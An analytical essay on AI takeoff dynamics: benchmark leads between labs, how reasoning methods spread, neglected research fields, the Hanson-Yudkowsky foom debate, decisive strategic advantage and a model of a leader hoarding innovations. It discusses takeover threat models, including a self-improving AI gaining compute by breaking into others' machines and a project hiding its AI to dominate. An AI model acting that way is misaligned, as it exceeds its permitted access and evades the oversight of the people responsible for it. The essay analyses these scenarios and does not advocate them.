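The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* points out that this could show either how exceptional GPT-4 was or how much fiercer competition has become. Companies also release models more often now, which shortens each model's stay at the top even if the competition is no closer. In eight of the 17 changes, OpenAI replaced its own model.

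Leads are much longer when measured by company instead of by model. By Epoch AI's release dates and scores, OpenAI led for more than six months from September 2024, for seven months from April 2025, and for almost six months from December 2025. Google led twice between those periods, for about three weeks each time. So one company can be ahead most of the time even when the median lead for a model is seven weeks.

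Many of the differences are also within the scores' margin of error. At 14 points a year, seven weeks of progress adds about two points, and a model's score can be wrong by two or three. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.3 points. o1-mini, released in September 2024, a year and a half after GPT-4, was the first model whose whole 90% range lies above GPT-4's. Epoch AI accepts that leads would be longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

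Lags between groups of developers depend on the test and on the definition of catching up.

| Who trails whom | Measure | Average lag, except where noted |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models behind closed ones, January to May 2026 | Epoch's index | 4 months |
| The same, if the open model's score must be strictly higher | Epoch's index | 6 months |
| Chinese models behind American ones since 2023 | Epoch's index | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
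| Open-weight models behind closed ones, 2026 | Furniture-assembly test | About 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 behind the first closed model at its level, June 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months (one model) |

The four-month figure comes from a lenient test, in which Epoch AI treats an open model as having caught up unless the older closed model is better by a statistically significant margin. The gap averaged 8 points, with a 90% range of 7 to 11. Epoch thinks the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions their developers can't practise on. The figure for Chinese models is also Epoch's, and the furniture test, which asks models to reason about photographs of IKEA assembly, appears in its *Open-weight models*. The last row comes from yaroslavvb (2026), *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which measures the time since any closed model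 first reached the open model's score. The best closed model on the same date was nine points above GLM-5.2, so the 3.4-month figure doesn't measure how far GLM-5.2 was behind the best closed model.

The frontier has advanced steadily since the first reasoning models, regardless of who led. Each of the 13 models that have led since September 2024, up to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, was within 2.2 points of Epoch AI's straight line when it came out, which is less than two months of progress. This is better evidence of smoothness than short leads are, but Epoch fitted the line afterwards, to a period that starts just after the biggest change in the data.

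Later scores are still fairly close to the trend line. Epoch AI gives GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, a score of 167, when the trend line was at 165. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*, a page that compares that model with others, shows a newer best score of 173. The trend line reaches only 170 at the end of 2026, with a 90% range of 166 to 176, so progress may have sped up somewhat. But Epoch recalculates all scores as it adds data, which has moved Claude Opus 4.5 from 150 to 152, so recalculation could account for a point or two of the difference.

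### How reasoning models spread

The best historical case of both effects of correlation began in the summer of 2024, when the leading developers were very close. In mid-August, Anthropic's best model scored 130 on Epoch's index, OpenAI's and Meta's scored 129, and Google's scored 127. Progress had been slow since GPT-4, at about 3 points a year, but it soon sped up, so the close race was not a reliable sign that progress would stay gradual.

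OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September and the full o1 on 17 December. Between June and December the frontier rose by almost 13 points, about four years of progress at the earlier rate. This is the largest change in pace on the index. The table lists the first model from each rival to match o1-preview's score of 135.8 or o1's score of 142.7, according to Epoch AI's data.

| Developer | First to match o1-preview | Lag | First to match o1 | Lag |
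|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1 | 4.3 months | V3.2-Exp | 9.4 months |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 4.3 months | Gemini 2.5 Pro | About 3 months |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.4 months | Claude Opus 4 | 5.1 months |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 6.9 months | Grok 4 | 6.7 months |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B | 7.5 months | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.2 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 18.8 months | Muse Spark | 15.7 months |

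Five rivals matched o1-preview within eight months. Meta took more than a year and a half even though it had far more chips than DeepSeek, so a shared recipe and a large budget evidently don't guarantee that a company will catch up quickly.

The exact figures are less reliable than the general pattern. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came within a point of o1 after ten weeks, and an updated R1 did so after a little over five months. Counting these near-matches as matches would halve Anthropic's lag and shorten DeepSeek's by four months.

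Earlier advances seem to have spread more slowly. Using a separate set of machine-learning tasks, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that an open model took more than a year to match GPT-4, but R1 followed o1-preview by four months. It also finds that R1 was the first really capable open reasoning model, though it didn't fully catch up.

Rivals may have copied OpenAI, but the dates aren't enough to establish that. Reinforcement learning and step-by-step answers were both well known, so several companies could have been working on similar methods before September 2024. Rivals may also have developed their own methods in response to OpenAI's success. OpenAI didn't publish its training method, but it did show that training models to reason at length improves their results, which gave competitors a good reason to move people and chips onto the problem.

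The explanation affects how long a future company could keep its lead. If rivals needed OpenAI's details, a company that kept better secrets could have led for much longer. If they were about to find the method anyway, secrecy would have made little difference. If they only needed to know that the method worked, a company could extend its lead by using a new method internally and releasing nothing. All three explanations fit a lag of four to eight months.

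The increases in each developer's best index score over the following two years, taken from Epoch AI's list, show what happened once the method had spread.

| Developer | August 2024 to August 2025 | August 2025 to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 21 points | 12 points |
| Alibaba | 19 | 12 |
| Google | 19 | 11 |
| DeepSeek | 17 | 13 |
| Anthropic | 14 | 18 |
| Meta | 4 | 22 |

Four of the six developers improved quickly in the first year and more slowly in the second, which looks like a shared surge. The gap between the best and worst of the six grew from 5 points in August 2024 to 17 a year later, mostly because of Meta. It shrank to 7 the year after, because the two developers that gained least in the first year gained most in the second.

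Two years are too few to estimate ρ, but the pattern suggests that developers who fall behind tend to catch up. The formula for the effective number leaves this out because it treats each year's luck as independent of the last. A field in which laggards catch up can have large differences between developers in any one year and still behave much like a single project over a decade.

### A steady index and a sudden benchmark

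Scores on one benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, rose much less steadily than the index in 2026. The test puts an AI into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal. Human testers solve essentially all of the environments. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* that the best score at launch in March 2026 was 0.5%, by Claude Opus 4.6. The foundation scored Claude Opus 5 at 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

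The index moved much less. Opus 4.6 scores 155 and Astra 167, a gain of 12 points between models released seven months apart. That is only about four points more than the trend would give over the same period.

The two records are compatible because of how benchmark scores relate to ability. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark. Near the bottom of the curve, a model can improve a lot and still fail nearly everything. In the steep middle section, a small improvement raises the score a great deal. The curve is logistic, which means that each extra point on the index multiplies the odds of success by a fixed amount:

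score / (1 − score) = c × r^(index score)

Here c and r are constants for the benchmark. A score of 0.5% means odds of 1 to 199, and 62.7% means odds of about 1.7 to 1. The odds therefore rose roughly 330-fold over 12 index points, or by a factor of about 1.6 per point. A benchmark with this curve goes from 10% to 90% in nine index points, which takes under eight months at the usual rate, without any jump in general ability.

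The third model, Opus 5, provides a rough check on the curve through the other two. It scores 161.6 on the index, for which the curve predicts about 11% on ARC-AGI-3, but it got 30%. The curve would fit if its index score were 164, which is just inside Epoch's 90% range for that model. Opus 5 may also be better at this kind of task than its general score implies, and three models are too few to tell which explanation is right.

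Test conditions also affect scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims a score of 99.9%, not 62.7%. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that the same model earned both scores. Astra scored higher with a custom setup that let it keep its own reasoning from one move to the next. The standard setup removes that reasoning after each move so that models from different companies are compared on equal terms. On the curve above, the custom setup helped about as much as 13 extra index points would have, which is more than the difference between Opus 4.6 and Astra.

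Benchmark designers also add to the impression of jumps. They look for tasks that current models fail, because a test that every model passes is useless, so scores on new benchmarks tend to start near zero. Progress then looks like a leap when models reach the steep part of the score curve.

The leap on ARC-AGI-3 was still real. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, calling Astra's result "a meaningful step change", though the foundation also stressed that closed, rule-bound puzzles don't capture the complexity of the real world. An index that combines more than 50 benchmarks will hide a sudden gain in any single skill. If we care whether an AI can do one particular dangerous thing, the steep curve for that task may be a better guide than the index. Smooth general progress can carry several companies over the same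 threshold within weeks of each other. Anthropic and OpenAI both made their large gains on ARC-AGI-3 within six weeks.

### What the companies haven't released

All these leads and lags compare models that the public can use or that outsiders have been able to test. Epoch AI notes that the leading closed labs don't always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Live Science reports that OpenAI abandoned its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 over safety concerns. If a rival had then released a model better than OpenAI's public ones, it would have appeared to take the lead, even if OpenAI had a better model internally.

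OpenAI released its flagship model GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the model scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 points above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. By those figures, Fable 5.2 was roughly level with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had launched eleven weeks before GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI made the comparison itself, and IBTimes UK reports that Fable's score left out nine of the 122 tasks.

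An eleven-week gap between the companies' released models could correspond to almost any gap between their internal ones. If Anthropic had a better model still in testing, the internal gap could be zero, or Anthropic could be ahead. If OpenAI was already using a better one for its own research, the gap could be much longer.

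## What if the decisive advance comes from a field few projects work in?

Thousands of people work on AI, but most of them train the same kind of system. If the decisive advance comes from a different approach that only a handful of people work on, the many projects using the common approach may do little to make takeoff smoother.

A commenter on Yudkowsky and Christiano's 2021 exchange raised this objection and called the neglected approach "Technology X". If a small group invented it and AI suddenly became far more capable, someone who believes that crowded fields progress smoothly could still defend that theory afterwards by saying that AI was crowded but Technology X wasn't. If the theory can explain a jump as easily as steady progress, it isn't much help in predicting which will happen.

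Start-ups raise the same difficulty. A small company sometimes succeeds where large ones with money and good reason to try have failed. Whether its field was crowded depends on how broadly the field is defined. Many companies make software, but perhaps few worked on the problem it solved. Similarly, many people built balloons and airships before 1903, but few tried to build aeroplanes. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* quotes the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who dismissed heavier-than-air flight as "impractical and insignificant, if not utterly impossible".

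One reply was to average over all start-ups, including the failures. If start-ups as a group earned 100% a year while the rest of the economy earned 5%, people in large fields would be missing something big. If they earn 10%, the successes look like an ordinary reward for taking risks. The objector answered that this misses the point, because one small group could succeed at advanced AI even if most attempts fail.

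Yudkowsky thinks the software industry between 1980 and 2000 refutes Christiano, because small teams kept beating big corporations. Christiano replies that large groups with huge budgets will usually beat small ones in AI, and that even a clever team needs a lot of hardware. He guesses that a year of software progress is worth about as much as doubling the hardware. At that rate, a group with a hundredth of the leader's chips would need software 6.6 years ahead of the leader's to keep up. But this estimate may not apply to Technology X, which could need far fewer chips than existing methods.

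### Two curves crossing

Christiano's main answer is that observers would foresee a new approach overtaking existing ones, because new approaches usually start out worse and, in a large field, attract serious investment before they take the lead. He gives solar power, digital computers and deep learning as examples. Another commenter expected at least three years' warning before Technology X led to transformative AI.

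The amount of warning depends on how fast the new method improves. If it starts with a tenth of the old method's performance, it catches up in about 3.3 years if its relative performance doubles every year, or about 3.3 months if it doubles every month. Progress is continuous in both cases, but a government would have time to do much only in the first.

The aeroplane started out worse than the airship. In 1901, Alberto Santos-Dumont flew an airship about 11 kilometres, to the Eiffel Tower and back. The Wright brothers' longest flight on their first successful day, in December 1903, covered 260 metres. By October 1905 they could fly 39 kilometres, though the best airships could go further. Their progress was fairly steady, but few people were following it, so it gave most people no warning. The US Army didn't order an aeroplane from them until 1908.

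Yudkowsky doubts that investors would track the right measure of progress. He imagines investors who fund animals for their speed and so choose cheetahs over early humans, who ran more slowly. Humans now travel much faster than cheetahs, but only because they became intelligent enough to build vehicles, and by then they already dominated the planet. Similarly, he argues, money spent on factory robots doesn't directly advance the branch of AI that leads to general intelligence.

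Christiano thinks this view of AI is mistaken, but says he would still expect warning if it were true. He argues that the branch leading to AGI would be mediocre before it was great, and that a mediocre version would be "spectacularly valuable" for speeding up research. Language models have since attracted enormous investment while still falling well short of human researchers at many tasks. That fits his prediction if language models are the branch that leads to AGI. If they aren't, the decisive advance may still come from a field that few projects work in.

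The essayist Gwern pointed out that people did spend fortunes on the equivalent of a better cheetah, a faster horse. Breeders made horses at least a quarter faster after the mid-1800s, but then cars and aircraft became far faster than any horse. Christiano replied that cars replaced horses slowly, after people had built many bad cars. Another commenter thought this made things worse for investors in horses, who could safely ignore bad cars for years until cars suddenly became good enough.

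### What the two sides still disagreed about

By the end of the discussion, the objector mostly agreed that a new idea rarely makes performance jump immediately, because turning it into a working system takes a lot of detailed work. The objector still held that new ideas change the rate of progress, so people can't safely extrapolate a trend past them. Christiano found this broadly compatible with his own view. He thought AI was unlikely to look very different within five years but might well within twenty. Five years later, the leading systems are still mostly large transformers, so the first half of that forecast has held up.

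They also disagreed about how much work it takes to put an idea into effect. The objector thinks it takes little in software, because processors and operating systems already handle many details. A dangerous AI might need even less work, since it wouldn't need a polished interface or customers. But the first version might run too slowly to do much. Christiano guesses that only about 10% of progress on algorithms for problems people care about comes from big jumps, with progress measured on a logarithmic scale.

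Another dispute was about how much weight to give each subfield when averaging their progress. A broad field progresses more smoothly than a narrow one because it averages over many subfields, but how smoothly depends on the weights. Suppose AI has ten subfields that each normally gain 10 points a year, and one gains 110 points in a single year. If all ten count equally, the average rises by 20 points, which is one extra year of progress. If the fast subfield accounts for 90% of what matters, the weighted average rises by 100 points, which is nine extra years of progress. The objector thinks a few advances have far more impact than the rest, so even a correctly weighted average would be fairly jumpy. The atomic bomb mattered far more than most other military technology, though the Manhattan Project might look like a small advance in an average over all of it.

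The exchange included a small test case: EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from 100,000 frames of play, while DeepMind's MuZero had used 200 million. Yudkowsky at first thought this might falsify Christiano's view. But MuZero had apparently reached a higher standard of play, and Gwern put the real gain in efficiency at about fourfold. Christiano wasn't surprised, because he guessed that the two previous years had brought gains of about fourfold and twofold. He also noted that learning from so little data hadn't been a major aim of MuZero. DeepMind turned out to have a similar unpublished result, so at least two teams had worked on this neglected problem.

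### Thirty teams in one field or in ten

Suppose thirty teams would each take five years on average to succeed alone, with the same chance of success every month. If all thirty work on the same problem, the first team's average lead over the second is 5/29 years, or about two months. If they split equally among ten separate fields, with three teams in each, the average lead within a field is 5/2 years, or two and a half years.

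| | Thirty teams in one field | Three teams in each of ten fields |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for the first success in a given field | 2 months | 20 months |
| Average lead in a given field | 2 months | 2.5 years |
| Average length of the longest lead in any field | 2 months | 7.3 years |

Counting only the total number of teams misses the difference between thirty teams in one field and thirty divided among ten. The advantage of dividing them is that the world eventually gets ten different discoveries instead of thirty versions of one. But some team will probably also get a very long lead in its field.

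These leads assume that nobody changes fields. Suppose the first success in one field is public, and the 27 teams in the other nine fields all switch to it, which takes them a year. The average lead then falls from two and a half years to about eleven months. If they need only six months to switch, it falls to about seven months. If they had noticed the field's promise early and joined before anyone succeeded, as Christiano expects, the lead would be closer to two months. If the success is secret, they have no reason to switch, so the lead stays at two and a half years.

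### When a system needs parts from several fields

The decisive advance might also combine work from several fields. Suppose an AI system needs one component from each of the ten fields. With three teams per field, the last component arrives after 4.9 years on average, and for the final 20 months only that component is missing. If all thirty teams knew which component was missing and could work on it, they would find it in about two months.

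How abruptly ability rises depends on whether an incomplete system is useful. Suppose three components each have a quality between 0 and 1, and

ability = a × b × c

If a and b are both 0.9 but c is 0, the system's ability is 0. If someone then invents a version of c with a quality of 0.9, ability jumps to 0.73. But if c improves by 0.1 a year from the start, ability rises by about 0.08 a year.

A poor substitute for the missing component also makes the rise less abrupt. If engineers can get by with a version of c at 0.3, ability is already 0.24, so the proper component triples it instead of creating it from nothing. The substitute can be a person. A model that writes good code but chooses experiments badly is still useful if a researcher chooses them. Combining components therefore causes a large jump only if the last one arrives suddenly and neither a partial version nor a person could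 do much of its job beforehand.

How far one developer gets ahead depends on who can get the last component. If its inventors publish it, every developer that already has the other components can add it within months, so AI ability rises abruptly but nobody gets far ahead. If one developer has all the other components and keeps the last one secret, that developer makes the same jump and gains a long lead.

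### AlexNet

The image-recognition network AlexNet is a good test of these arguments because a small team beat its many rivals with an approach most of them had neglected. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, trained it on two consumer graphics cards and entered it in the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs. Most rivals used hand-designed visual features, while AlexNet learned its own.

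AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* measures how far AlexNet departed from the previous trend. The best error rate in the ImageNet contest fell 2.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2011, from 28.2% to 25.8%. AlexNet then reached 16.4%, a further drop of 9.4 points. At the earlier rate, that drop would have taken 3.9 years instead of one, so AlexNet was about three years ahead of trend. Raw error rates may understate the jump, because cutting errors from 2% to 1% is probably harder than cutting them from 50% to 49%. The jump is four years if measured by the logarithm of the error rate, and six if measured by its reciprocal. All these estimates rest on a trend only two years long, so they could be far off.

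The faster progress after AlexNet mattered more. The best error rate had fallen by about 9% between 2010 and 2011. After AlexNet it fell by about 40% a year, reaching 3.57% in 2015, according to *Epoch when the rule-based paradigm lost to the weighted sum paradigm*. At the earlier pace, the same improvement would have taken 17 years instead of three. By 2015, programs had also passed the 5.1% error rate of the better human annotator in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*. So Christiano is right that AlexNet wasn't a huge jump in performance, but extending the old trend would have badly underestimated later progress, as the objector says.

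AI Impacts date LeNet, an earlier and worse network of the same general kind as AlexNet, to 1998. But such networks needed far more labelled images and computing power to handle varied photographs. Nvidia made its graphics chips much easier to use for general calculation in 2007, and the ImageNet database of labelled images appeared in 2009. AlexNet was therefore partly a combination of components from different fields. Neural networks could already read handwritten digits without all of these components, which may be one reason AlexNet's jump in 2012 wasn't larger.

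Deep networks had also begun to beat older methods in speech recognition, which gave some warning to anyone who followed both fields, but few vision researchers acted on it. Entropic Thoughts' *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?* notes that only one or two contest entries used deep learning in 2012, and almost all did a year later. This fits Christiano's qualification that in small areas people may ignore a new method until it overtakes the old one. The Toronto team had published its method, and its lead was also short, as a different team won the contest in 2013.

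### From many fields to one architecture

For several years after AlexNet, image researchers mostly used convolutional networks, which detect the same local patterns anywhere in a picture, while language researchers often used recurrent networks, which process words one after another. The transformer gradually replaced both in much of this work.

Transformers seem to have overtaken convolutional networks in image recognition as training sets grew. In 2020, a team at Google found that a transformer did slightly worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained on a standard-sized set of images, but better when trained on a much larger one. Anyone who read the paper could see both the weakness and how to get around it. In 2023, Google DeepMind's RT-2 used a model trained on images and text to control a robot. Yudkowsky had used robotics as his example of a separate branch in 2021, so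 this counts somewhat against his view.

The change was harder for people whose expertise lay in the older methods. *Mo Putera's Shortform* quotes a Quanta Magazine oral history in which language researchers describe their field splitting over large language models. Liam Dugan remembers "the breakdown of the whole field", with the linguists distrusting the new systems and others somewhere in between.

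In the thirty-team example, AI moved from something like ten fields of three teams each towards one field of thirty. A better way to train transformers can now help with text, images and robots, and many teams can adopt it quickly. But fewer people now work on anything else.

### Other approaches in 2026

Some of the largest projects pursuing alternatives to language models have closed. Two of the four biggest projects in the 2020 survey of AGI projects, the Human Brain Project and Blue Brain, were studying or simulating the brain. The first ended in 2023 and the second at the end of 2024. Investors have since put large sums into newer companies whose founders think that language models leave out something important.

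| Organisation and founder | Approach | Reason | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs, Yann LeCun | Models that learn to predict how the world will change | Text alone doesn't teach a system how the physical world works | About $1 billion, March 2026 |
| World Labs, Fei-Fei Li | Models of three-dimensional space | Intelligence also requires understanding and acting in physical space | $230 million by 2024, about $1 billion more in February 2026 |
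| Ineffable Intelligence, David Silver | Learning by trial and error from the system's own experience | Learning from human data makes it hard to go beyond what people know | About $1.1 billion, April 2026 |

All three raised this money well before overtaking language models in general ability, as Christiano would expect. But the amounts are small for the field. Spent entirely on Nvidia's H100 chips at roughly $30,000 each, $1 billion would buy about 33,000, or 2% of the computing power OpenAI had access to at the end of 2025.

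These companies also overlap more with the main field than their aims suggest. LeCun's group at Meta used transformers in its models that predict the world, and developers of language models already use trial-and-error learning to train them to reason. Google DeepMind builds models of interactive worlds as well as language models. If one of the newer companies succeeds publicly, the largest developers will have staff who understand the method and far more chips to run it on. They would find it much harder to copy an approach that used none of their existing methods, or one whose inventors kept it secret.

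Even a small chance of such an approach can greatly increase the expected lead. Suppose 27 of the thirty teams work on language models, three work on one alternative, and no team switches. The average lead is 2.3 months if language models produce the decisive advance and 30 months if the alternative does. If the alternative has a 20% chance of producing it, the expected lead is nearly eight months, and about three-quarters of that comes from the field with three teams.

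## Once AI does the research, can one project outpace all the others?

In the examples so far, people have done the research, so pulling ahead in AI didn't make a project better at research. If AI systems do most of the research, the project with the best AI also has the best researchers, which might help it widen its lead. But the other projects' AI researchers improve too, and those projects can buy or copy some of what the leader has.

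### The debate of 2008

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this question on a shared blog in 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints the exchange. "Foom" is their word for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that uses its tools to build better tools, keeps the best ones to itself, and plans to reveal itself only when it can dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was the team led by Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart never claimed he would take over the world, but if the reasoning behind UberTool were right, his team should have raced ahead of everyone else. Instead it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke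 up. Hanson's explanation is that tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

He also listed what affects the gap between the best competitor and the rest. The gap is wider when competitors' resources differ a lot and when quality depends on a few crucial choices. It is narrower when information leaks, when competitors share standards, and when firms need inputs from one another. With more competitors, the best one is further above the average but closer to the second best, as with the normal distribution in the earlier examples.

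Yudkowsky agreed with the list but thought it lacked the most important item, which he called recursivity, meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. Evolution produced brains without being redesigned by them, and people developed science while keeping much the same brains as the first farmers. In both cases, whatever was doing the improving stayed almost fixed, whereas an AI that could rewrite itself would have no such fixed part.

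He illustrated the difference with a wheelbarrow. Pushed at a steady metre a second, it covers 10 metres in ten seconds. If its speed instead always equals its distance from the start (five metres a second at five metres, for example), a wheelbarrow that sets off from the one-metre mark will be 22 kilometres away after ten seconds.

Yudkowsky expected self-improvement to have a threshold, like the chain reaction in a pile of uranium. If each improvement an AI makes to itself leads on average to 0.9 more, ten improvements lead to a total of 100 and the process dies out. If each leads to 1.1 more, the fiftieth round alone brings almost 1,200. A slowly improving AI could cross the threshold with more computing power, which it might get by renting it or by breaking into other people's machines.

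This explains why he expected an AI to improve quickly, but he had separate reasons for thinking one system would do it alone. He argued that AIs with different designs would find it hard to exchange what they had learned. He also thought that one large mind would outperform many small ones communicating with each other, just as four chimpanzees together can't match a human. As Yudkowsky understood Hanson's alternative, many specialised AIs would trade knowledge and skills, and the whole economy would grow much faster without any one system producing most of the growth.

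Yudkowsky's argument doesn't require an extremely fast takeoff. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he says a two-year foom would be enough. One commenter objected that outsiders who noticed the AI after one year would have another year to destroy it. The reply was that keeping a secret for two years may be hard, but it is not unheard of.

Hanson still thought one team was quite unlikely to find a design change powerful enough to take it from tiny to dominating the world within weeks (*Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*). In a later book, quoted in Muehlhauser (2016), he says that for a local explosion to happen, a small team's AI would have to become better than the rest of the world combined at either innovation or theft.

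The evidence so far is mixed for both Yudkowsky and Hanson. The leading AI systems are generalists, which fits Yudkowsky's claim that a system able to do one demanding human job would be able to learn many others. But findings have spread between companies much as Hanson expected, and five rivals matched OpenAI's first reasoning model within eight months. Yudkowsky thought it possible but unlikely that programmers would push an AI fairly smoothly up to average human ability, and said it would count against him to some degree if they did. Much of the progress since then has looked like that. He also thought such a system couldn't continue smoothly to well above human level without an intelligence explosion, but nobody can test that claim yet.

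### How large an advantage would be enough?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks whether one project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough of an advantage in technology and other resources to dominate the world completely (the chapter is summarised in KatjaGrace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*). That depends on how far ahead the project is and how long takeoff lasts. A project with a six-month lead would finish a week-long takeoff before anyone else started, but the same lead would hardly matter if takeoff took 50 years.

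In the historical cases Bostrom considers, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead. He argues that a leader could win even if a second project starts its takeoff before the leader finishes. If progress keeps accelerating, a project only slightly behind in time could be far less capable when the leader reaches superintelligence. Faster spread of ideas would narrow the gap, and regulation or a government taking over the leading project could also narrow it.

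Grace adds, however, that copies of one system could together be more capable than all of humanity without anyone gaining a decisive advantage, because different companies and governments might control different copies.

In a dissenting passage for the same post, Paul Christiano argued that small groups with a new technology usually do research more slowly than the rest of the world, and earn more by selling the technology than by keeping it to themselves. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else. World output was then about $80 trillion a year, so even after that gain the team would produce an eighth as much as the world did. He noted that with a 1,000-fold gain, the team would still be smaller than the world's armed forces.

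The required gain is smaller for today's projects because they are much bigger. By the same reasoning, a team with a $50 billion budget would need a 200-fold gain. The computing power OpenAI had access to at the end of 2025 would cost about $52 billion to buy, at $30,000 per H100-equivalent.

One commenter objected that a project wouldn't need to match the whole economy, because it might only need to defeat the main armies, or it could steal resources instead of producing them. Christiano answered that AI seemed better suited to production than to war, so a government was more likely to seize a successful company's assets than the company was to steal everyone else's. He took more seriously the possibility that one kind of research could suddenly become more valuable than almost everything else, so that a company doing it could go from 0.01% of the world's resources to 90%.

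### A model of hoarding

Comparing a project with the whole world may set too high a bar. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a project can produce far less than everyone else combined and still pull ahead by hoarding, which means keeping its findings private while using what others publish.

Suppose there are ten projects. Nine make 10 innovations a year each and the leader makes 12. No two projects make the same innovation, and all innovations are equally useful. If every project publishes half of its work, the leader can use its own 12 plus five from each rival:

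12 + 9 × 5 = 57

Each rival can use its own 10, five from each of the other eight, and six from the leader:

10 + 8 × 5 + 6 = 56

If the leader stops publishing and nobody else does, it still has 57 but each rival has only 50.

| | New innovations the leader can use each year | Each rival | Leader's gain on a rival each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All publish half | 57 | 56 | 1 |
| Only the leader hoards | 57 | 50 | 7 |
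| Nobody publishes anything | 12 | 10 | 2 |

The leader makes 12 innovations a year and its rivals make 90 between them, so it never comes close to out-innovating the rest of the world. It pulls ahead of each rival by seven innovations a year because it can read their work and they can't read its work. But rivals acquire 50 innovations a year, so they could make up that difference in about seven weeks. When nobody publishes, the leader pulls ahead by just two a year, but a rival would need longer to catch up, over ten weeks, because it acquires only 10 a year.

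Knowledge would speed up research if better AI did the work. In this version of the model, each project starts with 100 innovations, and its yearly output is proportional to the number it can use. The leader still makes 12 a year for every 100 it can use, and each rival makes 10. If only the leader hoards, every rival's knowledge grows by 50% a year. The table compares a leader that starts level with its rivals to one that starts a year ahead.

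| Years | Starts level: extra innovations | Starts level: lead in time | Starts a year ahead: extra innovations | Starts a year ahead: lead in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 12 months |
| 1 | 7 | 1.3 months | 63 | 10.4 months |
| 2 | 18 | 2.3 months | 81 | 9.1 months |
| 5 | 107 | 3.9 months | 196 | 6.8 months |
| 10 | 1,005 | 4.8 months | 1,160 | 5.4 months |

The leader's number of extra innovations keeps growing, but its lead in time settles at about five months wherever it starts. This is because most of what the leader learns comes from its rivals' publications, which help the rivals too.

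A more productive leader's lead would level off at a higher value. If the leader made 25 innovations a year for every 100 it could use, its lead would approach 17 months. At 50 or more, the lead would never stop growing. At 50, the leader is five times as productive as any one rival with the same knowledge, and its research alone keeps pace with everything a rival learns from all sources. That is hard to achieve, but much easier than being more productive than the rest of the world combined.

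### Leaks, sales and coalitions

Hoarding innovations keeps the leader ahead only if enough of them stay secret. In the first version of the model, the leader stays ahead as long as fewer than seven of its 12 yearly innovations leak. If all 12 leaked, each rival would have 62 innovations a year and the leader would have 57, because the rivals would still keep half of their own work private.

Kokotajlo assumes, following a remark by Christiano, that AI will bring something like the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. He doesn't expect leaks and spying to speed up nearly as much, since they depend on people and institutions that will change more slowly. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. But Britain tried and failed to stop its early industrial technology from spreading abroad. Kokotajlo replies that a whole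 economy leaks more than a single AI project.

Thieves who copied a trained model would have a working AI researcher, whereas thieves who stole the plans for a factory or a bomb would still have to build it. They would need enough chips to run the model, and they might not know how to improve it. Bostrom argued that even a group that could watch a rival closely might need months to change its approach. One commenter on Grace's post didn't see why it would take that long if the group could run the rival's code. Another suggested that the group might be slow to accept that its own approach was losing, or might have the wrong hardware.

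A project that keeps its technology private also gives up sales. Kokotajlo thinks it could run on money from investors, a parent company or a government for about five years, and points out that DeepMind was then losing its parent company about a billion dollars a year. Christiano objects that selling technology pays for more research, so a project that refuses to sell will fall behind. This would matter more in a fast-growing economy. If a rival started with the same budget as the leader, and the rival's budget doubled every year with its revenue while the leader's stayed the same, the rival would have eight times the leader's budget after three years.

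In the simple model, hoarding keeps the leader ahead even if its own research output falls a lot. It gets 45 innovations a year from its rivals' publications, so it stays ahead of their 50 as long as it makes more than five itself. The leader may also be able to sell its technology while keeping its innovations secret. One commenter noted that Google sells access to its search engine without revealing how the ranking works. An AI company can do the same by selling its model's answers, although rivals could then train their own models on those answers, which is called distillation.

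Rivals could also shut the leader out by publishing only to one another. Each would then still have 50 innovations a year, while the leader would have only its own 12. How much a leader gains by hoarding therefore depends on how openly others publish. Kokotajlo doubts that such a coalition would hold, because AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face, which is harder to share than goods. Christiano expected a coalition to look much like the world economy, with companies trading as usual.

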